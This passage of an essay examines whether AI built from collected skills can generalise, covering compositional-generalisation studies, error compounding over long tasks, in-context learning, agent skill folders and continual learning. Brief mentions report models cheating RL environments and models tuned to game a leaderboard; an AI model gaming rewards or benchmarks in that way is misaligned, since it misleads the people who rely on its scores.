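That is a guess about a process nobody has observed. Even if the plan worked, it wouldn't show that a collection of skills can cover whatever comes up. The collection would only need to cover AI research, and the system that went on to other jobs would be one that learns.

### Is there a core of learning to find?

The plan assumes that there is a much better way of learning for researchers to discover. Beren Millidge, who made the comparison with expert systems, thinks current models lack such a core of learning. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argues that better data explains much of the progress usually credited to better algorithms. For example, the language model Qwen3 has practically the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs vastly better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to larger training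 sets that are much closer to the tasks people test. Millidge says he offers no detailed evidence, but he suggests an experiment that could prove him wrong by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

He concludes that covering every human skill by hand would take a very long time and cost far too much, as the comparison with expert systems suggests. But people building an expert system had to write down how to solve a problem, while people building an RL environment only have to write down how to recognise a solution. Checking a proof or running a program's tests is often much easier than producing the proof or the program, and the model can find methods that the environment's designers never thought of. The advantage is smaller for a task such as making good slides, because people find it hard to say exactly what makes a slide good.

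The economist Robin Hanson doubts that there is any such core. In *Irreducible Detail*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he starts with fields where theory implies that no simple general method can predict the details. If a simple theory could predict a particular share's price, people would already have used it to get rich, and their trading would have removed the pattern. There also can't be a general way to break all codes, so a codebreaker has to know many specific things about codes and their weaknesses. Hanson thinks that brains and software are likewise clever mainly because they contain many powerful tools, none of them fully general, and that how these tools are organised makes only a small difference.

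If Hanson is right, intelligence comes about by collecting skills one at a time, so having to collect them this way is not a sign that something is missing. Millidge compares Qwen3 and Llama 2, which have nearly the same design but differ enormously because one learned from a better collection of training data. This comparison fits Hanson's view rather well, although Millidge draws the opposite conclusion from it.

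But the argument conflates what a system has to know with how it learns it. A taxi driver in a strange city has to learn the streets one by one, since no theory would let her deduce them, but she doesn't need a different way of learning each one. Forethought makes a similar point about the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Engineers developed it for text, then found that it also worked for images, sound and robot control. So even if the world is full of irreducible detail, as Hanson says, a system may be able to learn most of it with one method.

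His examples also suggest that coverage can never be complete. One reader commented under the post that some of these systems change when somebody learns to predict them. Traders abandon a strategy once competitors have copied it, and people replace a code once someone has broken it. In such fields, new kinds of problems keep appearing, and successful AI systems make them appear faster.

### Skills made to order

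Even if no collection can be complete, adding each missing skill when someone needs it might be enough. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a future like this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and called it Comprehensive AI Services. He suggests looking at how research and development produces AI systems and at what tasks, or services, those systems perform, and he objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can increasingly automate it.

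In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides from a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) wrote, "Automated service development is general intelligence". Suppose a hospital wants a service that reads a new kind of scan, and none exists. A development service collects examples, trains a model on them, tests it and hands it over. The new service has one narrow skill and may never change, but the development service can go on to the next request.

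Drexler's proposal is consistent with the argument that no fixed set of skills is generally intelligent, because his set keeps growing. His development service closely resembles what Chollet calls an intelligent system, and the services it develops resemble the skill programs such a system produces. By Chollet's measure, the development service's intelligence would depend on how much experience it needed for each new service. If it needed a million labelled scans every time, it could be very useful but not very intelligent.

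In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasted a task-based approach, in which developers train a system specifically for each task, with a generalisation-based approach, in which a system handles new tasks with little or no training on them by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. The task-based approach can work very well when developers can collect plenty of data or let the system practise. But Ngo questioned whether it could train a system to be a chief executive, since nobody can run a company thousands of times to see which decisions turn out well.

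The commenter on Patel's essay suggests that a large group of AI copies might overcome this problem for many jobs. The group would identify the skills its members lacked, build environments to train them, and update every copy. It might still need 1,000 times as much experience as a person. If a person needs 100 hours of practice, the group would need 100,000, which 10,000 copies could collect by practising for ten hours each. The group would then learn faster than a person, even though each copy learned far more slowly.

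This requires many copies to practise the same skill at the same time. The commenter says winning a war is an exception, because the group can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Patel's biologist is another, since only one lab prepares its slides exactly that way. Developers can simulate the missing practice if they know the rules well enough, as they do for Excel, but they know the rules less well for a war.

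### How fast is fast enough?

By 2026, developers could automate much of the work of making practice tasks for programming. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which starts from 450,000 recorded changes to public software. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. The pipeline then runs the project's tests before and after the change, and keeps the case only if the change makes a failing test pass without breaking anything else. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained. Models can also help build environments for office work. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, environments lose value so quickly that a developer who waits too long to buy one for making slides might as well have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra build it.

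Work that relies on human judgement takes longer. Kourabi and Patel report that contracts with experts usually last at least three months. Barber and Denain's interviewees had less trouble finding experts than managing them and checking their work, and one said that it takes "many many iterations" to make sure a model can't cheat. Another complained that AI-written copies of websites are often too buggy to be useful. Laboratory work is even slower, since many experiments take days. One biology experiment may also cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, whereas a model can attempt a programming task 64 times for very little money.

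Companies seldom publish how long it takes to go from noticing a missing skill to releasing a model that has it. What they do publish suggests that a small programming skill that a program can check might take days or weeks, while a skill that needs experts would more likely take months. The difference matters because a longer delay raises the floor. With new kinds of task replacing 0.5% of the work each month and a delay of six months, the worker with 30 tasks a day met at least one unseen kind on 60% of days. A delay of one month would reduce this to 14%, and one week to about 3%.

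A week is therefore fast enough for changes that last for years, such as a new tax form, and even for the biologist if her lab keeps its methods for a while and the pipeline is cheap. It is too slow for a customer who wants an answer this afternoon to a question that will never come up again. In that case the system has to rely on skills it already has or learn on the spot from the information available.

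## Can known skills be combined to handle situations never trained on?

Someone asks an AI assistant what it would cost to fly a 300-kilogram bronze statue from Lisbon to Oslo, including insurance and import tax. Probably nobody has trained a system on that question. But a system that can find freight rates, price insurance, look up a tax rule and convert currencies could answer it by using those skills in the right order and passing each result to the next step. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, the ability to solve a new task by combining known skills in a way that did not occur in training.

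The sceptics' separateness premise denies that a set of fixed skills can do this. If the premise is false, and most new situations are new combinations of familiar parts, a limited set of skills could cover an enormous range. The number of ways to choose 5 skills out of 1,000 is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

If the order matters, as it does when one step feeds the next, each combination of five skills can be arranged in 120 ways. Developers could never afford to train a model on every combination, since even one $1,000 task for each would cost more than $8,000 trillion. If a model could combine skills by itself, they would only have to pay for training on the individual skills.

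The count is only an upper limit, though. Many of the combinations make no sense, and a model that has all the skills may still be unable to combine them.

### "Jump" and "jump twice"

A child who knows what "twice" means and has just learned the word "jump" can jump twice without further lessons. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks could do the same. Their test, SCAN, is a set of simple commands that a network has to turn into sequences of actions. A network that had learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" usually failed at "jump twice", although it did well on new commands that were more like the ones it was trained on.

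Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a network could combine new words about as well as people do. They had trained it on a long series of small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings, a form of meta-learning. This gave it practice in learning and combining words, whereas the 2018 network had learned a set of commands. Much of the later evidence also suggests that a system has to practise combining skills.

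### Too many combinations to memorise

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use counting to argue that language models can combine skills in new ways, rather than only repeating combinations from their vast training text. If a model succeeds on even 10% of randomly chosen combinations, and there are far more combinations than its training text could contain, it must have succeeded on some that it never saw.

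Arora and Goyal also explain why we should expect such success. They say that understanding a short passage takes several skills at once. Their example is a sentence in which city councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To work out who feared violence, a reader has to resolve the pronoun, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. They assume that each passage requires a random selection of skills, and they measure competence at a skill or group of skills by how often the model correctly answers simple questions about passages that require it.

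Arora and Goyal prove that when a model's error is halved, their guarantee of its competence on pairs of skills becomes as good as the earlier guarantee for single skills. Mistakes in text follow the same pattern. If passages are joined in pairs, each pair contains a mistake about twice as often as a single passage does, so halving the model's error rate brings pairs back to the rate that single passages had before. Making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable part of its error, so two such steps extend the guarantee to groups of four skills, and three extend it to groups of eight.

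For example, if a world has 10,000 skills and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills, a larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be good at most groups of eight skills. There are more than 10²⁷ such groups. Even if every token in the training text began a passage that showed a different group, the text would contain fewer than one in 100 trillion of them.

The theory's guarantee applies only to text of the same kind as the training data, and even there some skills and combinations may go unlearned. It also depends on skills mixing at random. The theory therefore covers new combinations only in an unchanged world. If people started to combine skills in ways that the training text systematically avoided, the guarantee would not cover those combinations.

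### Writing with five skills at once

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested whether models could combine skills in practice. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each test, they picked k skills and a topic at random. The model then had to write a sensible passage on the topic that showed all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. Asked for four skills in a passage about duelling, GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist who claimed that victory was as certain as an object falling and that only uneven ground could cause a loss. The researchers tried some four-skill prompts themselves and took an average of more than seven minutes per prompt.

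GPT-4's best of three attempts received full marks on 94% of the skill pairs, 68% of the triples, 36% of the sets of five and 29% of the sets of six. GPT-3.5 received full marks on 20% of the triples and 4% of the sets of five, and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on only 2% of the triples. Some models that ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard did worse than it on Skill-Mix, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that those models were trained to score well on the leaderboard.

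To find out whether GPT-4 had seen the combinations before, they estimated how many appear in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text. They left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill whose name appeared in the passage. By their estimate, an average remaining skill appears at most 1.44% of the time and an average topic 0.22% of the time, in at most 50 billion sentences. The share of five-skill combinations that occur anywhere in the collection is then at most

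0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of these harder prompts. Even if it had memorised every combination in the collection, at least five of those twelve percentage points would still have come from new combinations.

This margin is thin because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 trained on. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) puts the corresponding figure at 11% for 2 trillion tokens of training text, almost as high as GPT-4's score. The result for six skills is more convincing. By the same formula, only about 0.16% of those combinations would occur in 2 trillion tokens, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%. Its training text would have had to be about 50 times larger to contain that many. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently of one another, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs.

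Zhao and colleagues then asked whether much smaller models could learn to combine skills. They used GPT-4 to write about 14,000 short texts that each showed one, two or three skills, and trained the models to imitate them. The texts combined only literary and rhetorical skills. Other skills, such as logic and common sense, appeared one at a time, and the researchers saved combinations of them for the test. The table shows how often LLaMA-2-13B-Chat received full marks on these held-out combinations.

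| Training | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| Texts with single skills | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| Texts with one to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

Training on single skills made the model much better at each of them but hardly any better at combining three. Training on combinations of literary skills made it better at combining logical ones, so it had learned something general about combining skills, which Zhao and colleagues call a meta-skill. GPT-4 graded the results, and they repeated part of the grading with Claude 3 Opus to check that GPT-4 wasn't biased towards its own style. They found the same trend. But they also point out that the skills are all closely related, since they are all ways of writing.

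### Practising in pairs

Some researchers suspect that RL only makes a model more reliable at using abilities it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. They invented 25 functions that alter a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so that the model could not have seen them in pretraining. For instance, if one function reversed a string and another doubled each letter, applying them in that order would turn "cat" into "ttaacc".

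The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, what each function does. Then they hid the definitions and used RL to train it on some of the functions, either singly or in pairs, rewarding only correct answers. They tested it on the other functions, which it had never practised combining. After training on single functions, it got about 90% of single-function problems right. The last column shows the scores a model would get if it were 90% reliable at each step and lost no accuracy by combining steps.

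| Functions applied in a row | After practice on single functions | After practice on pairs | With 90% reliability at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 25% | 64% | 81% |
| 3 | near 0% | about 30% | 73% |
| 4 | near 0% | about 15% | 66% |

Practice on pairs also helped with longer chains, though the scores fell much faster than the figures in the last column. The ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the individual skills for Countdown, but had practised combining only string functions, solved 35% of the three-step puzzles.

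How the model practised mattered too. When Yuan and colleagues trained it to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of triples. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* found a similar difference in an artificial language, where the researchers knew all the training data. Models trained with RL solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts, while imitation helped only at first. Zhao and colleagues' models, however, did learn to combine skills by imitating GPT-4.

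Several experiments in 2026 compared practice on single skills with practice on combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gave copies of the same model 300 steps of RL on either single operations or chains of three, then tested both on chains of four. The copy trained on single operations got 15% right and the copy trained on chains got 43%, both up from about 5%. *Composition-RL* (2026) used more ordinary mathematics problems, linked in pairs so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. On chains of three, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69% after this practice, compared with 40% after RL on separate problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78% and 58%.

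According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practising combinations of skills also improves the individual skills, but practising each skill separately may not be enough to teach a model to combine them. The paper recommends that developers prioritize multi-step tasks that a program can check. If this is right, a company that buys a separate environment for each skill is spending its money badly. But it doesn't need to buy trillions of combinations, because 1,000 skills form only about 500,000 pairs, and the models in these experiments managed new combinations after practising a small selection.

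Experiments conflict on how much a model must know before RL can teach it to combine skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that first learned enough single skills and then practised combining them through RL did better on the least familiar problems than one that started from worked examples of combinations. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), which chained together several small algebra problems, RL helped only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without them it made no progress, although it could solve each part.

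This may be because a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails, as noted earlier. Yuan and colleagues' model had been pretrained on ordinary text full of multi-step reasoning and could solve some pairs from the beginning, so RL had successes to reinforce.

### When the familiar method fails

The most pessimistic of these results comes from mathematics. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which a problem can go beyond a model's training. The easiest is exploratory generalisation, where the problem is a harder version of a familiar one. For example, a model that has learned to count the rectangles inside an octagon must count those inside a twelve-sided figure. Compositional generalisation requires a model to merge two methods it learned separately. In transformative generalisation, the familiar method fails or becomes impractically long, and the model needs a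 different one. For example, a model counting the words that can be made from a limited supply of letters can list the cases if there are few letters. If there are many, it is better to count as if the supply were unlimited and then subtract the words that use too many of some letter.

Sun and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. Its score on logic puzzles started at 30% and rose by 61 points on puzzles like those in training and by 53 points on harder ones. Training also greatly improved its use of the separate methods in the compositional test. But on problems that required combining two methods, it mostly gained six points or fewer. The largest gain was 15 points, when the two methods were closely related. On transformative problems, its score mostly stayed near zero.

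In one case, practice made the model worse at transformative problems about matrices. It solved 70% of them before training, but only 40% after practising a standard method on easier problems. Learning a skill can therefore keep a model from finding a better method, much as prior knowledge misled the players who went straight to the princess.

Yuan and colleagues reply that Sun and colleagues trained the model only on separate skills, so it had no reason to learn to combine them. The later experiments support this, but it may not be the whole explanation. In a chain of functions, the output of one is the input of the next. Sun and colleagues chose problems that a model can't solve by applying one method after another, so practice on chains might not help much with them.

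Computer programming provides some evidence that the way skills fit together matters. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The models could combine features they had learned separately, but their success rate stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as paths that repeat perfectly. The paper's explanation for the success is that programmers can merge pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

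### Small parts and long searches

Whether a model is missing a skill or has only failed to combine skills it already has depends on how finely one divides up its skills. For example, a model that can count and subtract may still fail to count all the words and subtract the bad ones. In one sense, it only failed to combine the two skills. Every computer program is built from a small set of basic instructions, so in that sense any computer already has all the parts of every program anyone will ever write. If the parts are that small, none is ever missing, but finding the right combination is nearly all of the work. Larger parts, such as "fill in a tax return", make combinations short and easy to find, but eventually a situation will require a part the system lacks.

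Any new situation consists of familiar parts if the parts are small enough, but it doesn't follow that a system could handle the situation in a reasonable time. Showing that the parts are familiar is therefore not enough to show that a system can handle new situations by combining known skills.

For a task with five steps and 1,000 skills to choose from at each, there are 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences. A system that tried a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all. If it could check each step separately, it would need at most 5,000 tries. If it could guess in advance which ten skills were plausible at each step, only 100,000 sequences would remain. The search time therefore depends on how well the system can check its progress and how good its guesses are. Pretraining can make the guesses much better, but they are least reliable in situations that look unlike anything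 in the training data or that only seem familiar.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) studied models that had to work out a combination of skills from examples in the prompt. It found that success depended largely on whether the model recognised that the task combined skills and matched each skill with the right step.

Robots that have learned a set of skills can still fail to combine them in new ways. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. After standard training, they often did well on combinations of skills that people had demonstrated, but much worse on other combinations of the same skills. The suspected reason is that the models had learned to associate what they saw with certain actions, which fails when someone asks for something different in the same scene. All three models tested did better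 on the undemonstrated combinations after training with a method designed to prevent this. Running separately learned skills one after another also helped with picking up and placing objects, but helped much less when the robot also had to press something.

The shape of a combination also affects how hard it is. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) analysed how a model learned to solve Countdown puzzles in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* The model learned to use more numbers than in training and to produce solutions with shapes it had not practised, so it was reusing parts of earlier solutions. But it learned balanced solutions such as (8 + 4) × (7 − 2) before deeply nested ones, and it continued to have trouble with those nested on the right, such as 8 + (4 × (7 − 2)). Perhaps this is because a model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to the first number and operation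 before working out the rest.

### Fifty steps without a mistake

A system that finds the right combination of skills still has to carry it out. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 95%. So a system that does well on tests of single skills can still fail most long tasks.

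In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied this problem by testing language models on long multiplication, logic puzzles and other tasks with many dependent steps. The models did well on small cases and failed as the number of steps grew. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in four leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Their accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems became more complex. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the level at which these failed is a poor guide to what is possible now.

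If the system in the example corrects three quarters of its mistakes, its failure rate per step falls from 2% to 0.5%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 78%. But if it also introduces errors into 1% of the steps it had got right, the chance falls back to about 47%. This can happen in practice. In about 38% of the wrong answers on the easiest OMEGA problems, the model had first found the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

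Models can fail at long problems for reasons other than accumulating errors. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix problems. As the problems grew harder, the share of its reasoning that went into calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and the share that went into guesses rose. The calculations it did carry out became, if anything, more accurate. So it failed partly because it stopped doing the steps, and fixing that might take different training from fixing steps done badly.

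Many practical tasks also provide checks that a sum on paper doesn't. A programmer can run the tests after each change, and a traveller who takes the wrong train can get off at the next station. Combining skills can work over long sequences when a system can notice and undo its mistakes, but it is risky when one wrong step does permanent damage.

### Which surprises have familiar parts?

Combining known skills covers many of the rare cases that make it hard to collect enough driving data. A traffic light on the back of a trailer is unusual, but a system that knows about both traffic lights and cargo knows enough to recognise that this light isn't directing traffic. Combining skills can also cover events nobody had imagined. For example, a driver can deal with Pokémon Go players by combining skills for handling crowds and inattentive pedestrians. This approach can therefore sometimes meet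 Chollet's stricter standard of handling what the developers didn't foresee.

Combining known skills doesn't help when a needed fact is missing. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, a self-driving car might have been able to adapt by mirroring everything it did on the left. But it couldn't have discovered that the rule had changed by combining those skills. It would have had to read the news or watch the other cars. Combining skills also can't make up for a missing component skill. Yuan and colleagues' model could transfer what it had learned about combining skills to Countdown only because it already had the individual skills for Countdown.

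How much combining skills improves coverage depends on how many of the unfamiliar tasks are new combinations of known skills. In the earlier example, the collection of skills didn't cover 6% of an office worker's tasks, and she met at least one of these tasks on 84% of days. If two thirds of them were new combinations of known skills, and the system handled all of those, the remaining 2% would still affect 45% of her days. The two thirds is an invented figure, and a system would not handle every combination, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

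The separateness premise is false in general, because models with fixed weights do solve problems by combining skills in ways they never practised. The sceptics can replace it with the weaker premise that no combination of fixed skills can handle a condition that depends on a new part or a new fact. To handle such a condition, a system has to acquire something it lacked when its training ended.

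## Can a model whose weights are fixed still learn new skills in use?

A language model can pick up a missing fact by reading it. If it is told in the prompt that Sweden will switch to driving on the right tomorrow, it can plan tomorrow's journey accordingly, without any change to its weights. Picking up a skill is harder, because the model has to work out what to do from examples or from its own mistakes. Some supporters of the skill-based approach say that training can also give a model a procedure for learning new skills. The weights would contain this procedure as well as finished skills, and it would keep working after training ended.

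### A rule from three examples

Suppose a prompt contains three examples of an invented operation called "mip", followed by a question:

mip 2 = 4, mip 0 = 0, mip 3 = 9, mip 5 = ?

The model can't have memorised the answer, because the word is made up. For each token in the prompt, it computes long lists of numbers that depend on that token and the ones before it, and it keeps these lists while it works. When it reaches the question, a mechanism called attention lets it draw on the lists for all three examples, and if all goes well it answers 25. The weights don't change. Only the stored lists are new, and if the user deletes the prompt, the model loses what it learned about "mip".

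One can describe this as a calculation with probabilities. Suppose that training has left the model expecting one of four rules.

| Rule | At first | After mip 2 = 4 | After mip 0 = 0 | After mip 3 = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the number | 40% | 40% | 67% | 0% |
| Add two | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiply the number by itself | 20% | 20% | 33% | 100% |
| Always answer 4 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

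The first example fits every rule, so their probabilities don't change. The second eliminates two rules, and the probabilities of the other two rise in proportion. The third eliminates one of those two, leaving a single rule.

The first column of percentages is a prior, meaning what the learner believes before it sees any evidence. In meta-learning, a system trains on many tasks so that it gets better at learning further ones, and this training is what supplies the prior. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, build on earlier findings that an agent with a memory, trained in this way, comes to act as if it were doing such a calculation. In simplified notation, it values each action a at

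Q(a) = Σ p(θ) · R(a, θ)

where θ is a possible rule or world, p(θ) is its current probability, and R(a, θ) is the reward the agent would expect from a if θ were true. After two examples, the answer "6" to mip 3 is worth 0.67 and the answer "9" is worth 0.33. The agent says 6, finds out that the answer is 9, and stops believing in doubling. No other way of learning does better on average, provided that tasks turn up in the proportions the prior gives them.

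Web text contains many tables, price lists and worked problems whose later entries follow the pattern of the earlier ones. A network that has to predict this text in pretraining benefits from picking up the pattern, even though nobody set the text as an exercise. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a language model could learn many tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

### Four centuries of practice at learning

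DeepMind trained an agent, AdA, specifically to learn in use, and described it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA moves around a simulated three-dimensional world of coloured objects. Each task has its own layout, goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. Some tasks hide these rules, so AdA has to experiment. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets but AdA's memory doesn't, so it can use what it found out in the first trial during the second.

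The researchers drew the training tasks from a pool of 25 billion and kept choosing ones at the edge of what AdA could do. Then they fixed AdA's weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks of the same kind. It improved on over 80% of them when given more trials. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its scores rose from trial to trial at least as steeply as human players' scores, although the players had complained of lag.

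AdA trained for 100 billion steps. At 7.5 steps per second of play, that is more than 400 years of practice, yet the trained agent adapts in minutes. The figures for AlphaStar measured only learning during training, which can be very slow even in a system that learns quickly in use.

According to Dwarkesh Patel's later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, AI companies are making much the same bet with language models. They hope that practice on millions of tasks in thousands of RL environments will produce a general ability to make progress on unfamiliar problems. If it does, wasteful training matters little, because the companies pay for it only once.

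### What is left after the session

AdA lost its memory whenever it moved to another task. Language models have the same problem. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described writing an article with a model whose first suggestions were all bad. Its suggestions became good after he rewrote a few paragraphs and showed it the results, but by the end of the session it had lost this understanding of his taste. Continual learning means continuing to learn in use and keeping what was learned, and these systems did not keep it.

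The simplest remedy is to keep the whole history in the prompt, but the lists of numbers the model stores for each token take up a lot of memory. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, *The next big breakthrough* puts them at 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens, or about an hour of video, would fill 320 gigabytes. Training stores only 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less, since the model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Models also tend to get worse as the prompt gets longer. Amodei told Patel that this can happen when a company trains a model on short prompts and then serves it with long ones.

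Notes take much less computing power. A harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, can save a summary of the session or let the model write files to read next time. People can also read the notes and correct them. But notes leave things out. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid improvements he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reasons for them. He compares learning from notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, writing down what went wrong, and handing the notes to the next student. No student would learn to play this way. The comparison works for skills like the saxophone, but people do teach one another a lot of office work through written instructions.

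### Skills in a folder

In 2023 a program called Voyager learned to play Minecraft by having GPT-4 write short programs for tasks like mining and fighting. It kept a library of the ones that worked and reused them. The agent skills of 2025 and 2026 are a more general version. Each is a folder with written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. The harness shows the model which folders are available, and the model opens the ones it needs. A folder takes up almost no storage and works with different models. Strictly speaking, it is a set of instructions, and the model has the skill only if it can follow them.

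In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such folders help by running 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as cybersecurity, finance and natural science. With folders prepared by people, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The folders held expertise for a whole class of problems, not the answer to the particular task. They helped most in natural science (a rise of 28.8 percentage points) and least in mathematics (9.7 points). Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered mathematics better. So a model with fixed weights can do tasks it would otherwise fail if somebody gives it written guidance on how to do them.

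It went badly when the models had to write the folders themselves.

| Harness and model | No folder | Written by people | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

Sometimes the model never opened what it had written, sometimes the writing used up effort that should have gone into the task, and sometimes the instructions were wrong but stated confidently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a smaller average loss of 1.3 points for an earlier version of the benchmark.

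But this was a poor test of learning from experience. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the models wrote their instructions after seeing the task and used them immediately. The instructions therefore contained nothing the models had learned from attempting the task. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment work, also found that self-written instructions usually didn't help at the first attempt, but it allowed the model only 12 turns to write them, reload them and solve the problem. It left open whether they would help if the model had many attempts in which to test and correct them.

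Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, came closer to testing this. They compared several methods by which models turn experience into written skills, and models did better with every method than with no skills. The methods worked on tasks with a clear, repeatable procedure but struggled on open-ended ones, and stronger models didn't reliably write better instructions.

A growing library also makes it harder for the model to choose the right skill, so it may follow the wrong instructions even when it has the right ones. Li and colleagues counted about two million publicly available skills, and *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work in which agents with large libraries failed because they picked the wrong skill.

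### Changing the weights after all

The other way to make learning last is to give up fixed weights. In test-time training, a system turns the material it is given into a small training set. With the mip examples, it could hide one of the three, adjust its weights until it predicted the hidden one from the other two, repeat this for each of the others, and then answer the question. This requires a short training run for every task, and with so little data the system may fit the three examples without finding the rule. The learning lasts only if the new weights are stored, and a full copy of a 70-billion-weight model takes 140 gigabytes per user. Researchers therefore often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones.

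Continual training updates the model that everybody uses. The code editor Cursor, for example, suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. This works because all those requests provide data for learning the same thing. *The next big breakthrough* argues that nobody had yet shipped a model that learned different things for different users, because one person's session contains too little data for the usual kind of weight update. A start-up called Engram wants to do something close to per-user learning by putting a team's knowledge into the weights, according to *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

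Patel thinks self-distillation may get around the shortage of data. The teacher is the model with its whole session in the prompt, and the student is the same model without the session. A teacher that has seen the three mip examples answers 25. The student sees only "mip 5 =", and training shifts its weights until it also answers 25. Nobody needs to build a grading program, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. But the student can only learn what the teacher worked out, so if the teacher has the wrong rule, the student's weights will be trained on that rule.

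He also describes a more speculative idea he calls dreaming, in which a model builds a simulation of its work and practises there. A system called EfficientZero did this for Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner with the same two hours of play, because it had played many more games in simulation. Simulating a company is much harder, and a model that understood the company well enough to simulate it might not need the practice.

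Models that keep changing are also harder to check. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, warns that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, unchanging model. If a company tests its model in March and lets it learn from users until June, the model it sells in June is different from the one it tested.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

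Training a network on something new can destroy what it learned before. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper on testing continual learning, researchers described this in 1989, and it later became known as catastrophic forgetting.

A toy network with two weights shows how learning a new skill can erase an old one. The network multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. The first task has inputs 1 and 1 and the right answer 2, which the network gives when both weights are 1. The second task has inputs 1 and 0 and the right answer 3. Training the same network on the second task raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because its input is 0. The network now answers 4 on the first task. Weights of 3 and −1 would have been right on both tasks, so the network could have kept both skills. It lost the first because the second task's data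 contained no information about what to preserve.

If training alternates between the two tasks, the network arrives at 3 and −1. This remedy, called replay, requires keeping old examples and training on them again. Other methods resist changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, which makes new learning harder, or freeze the old weights and add new ones, which makes the network grow.

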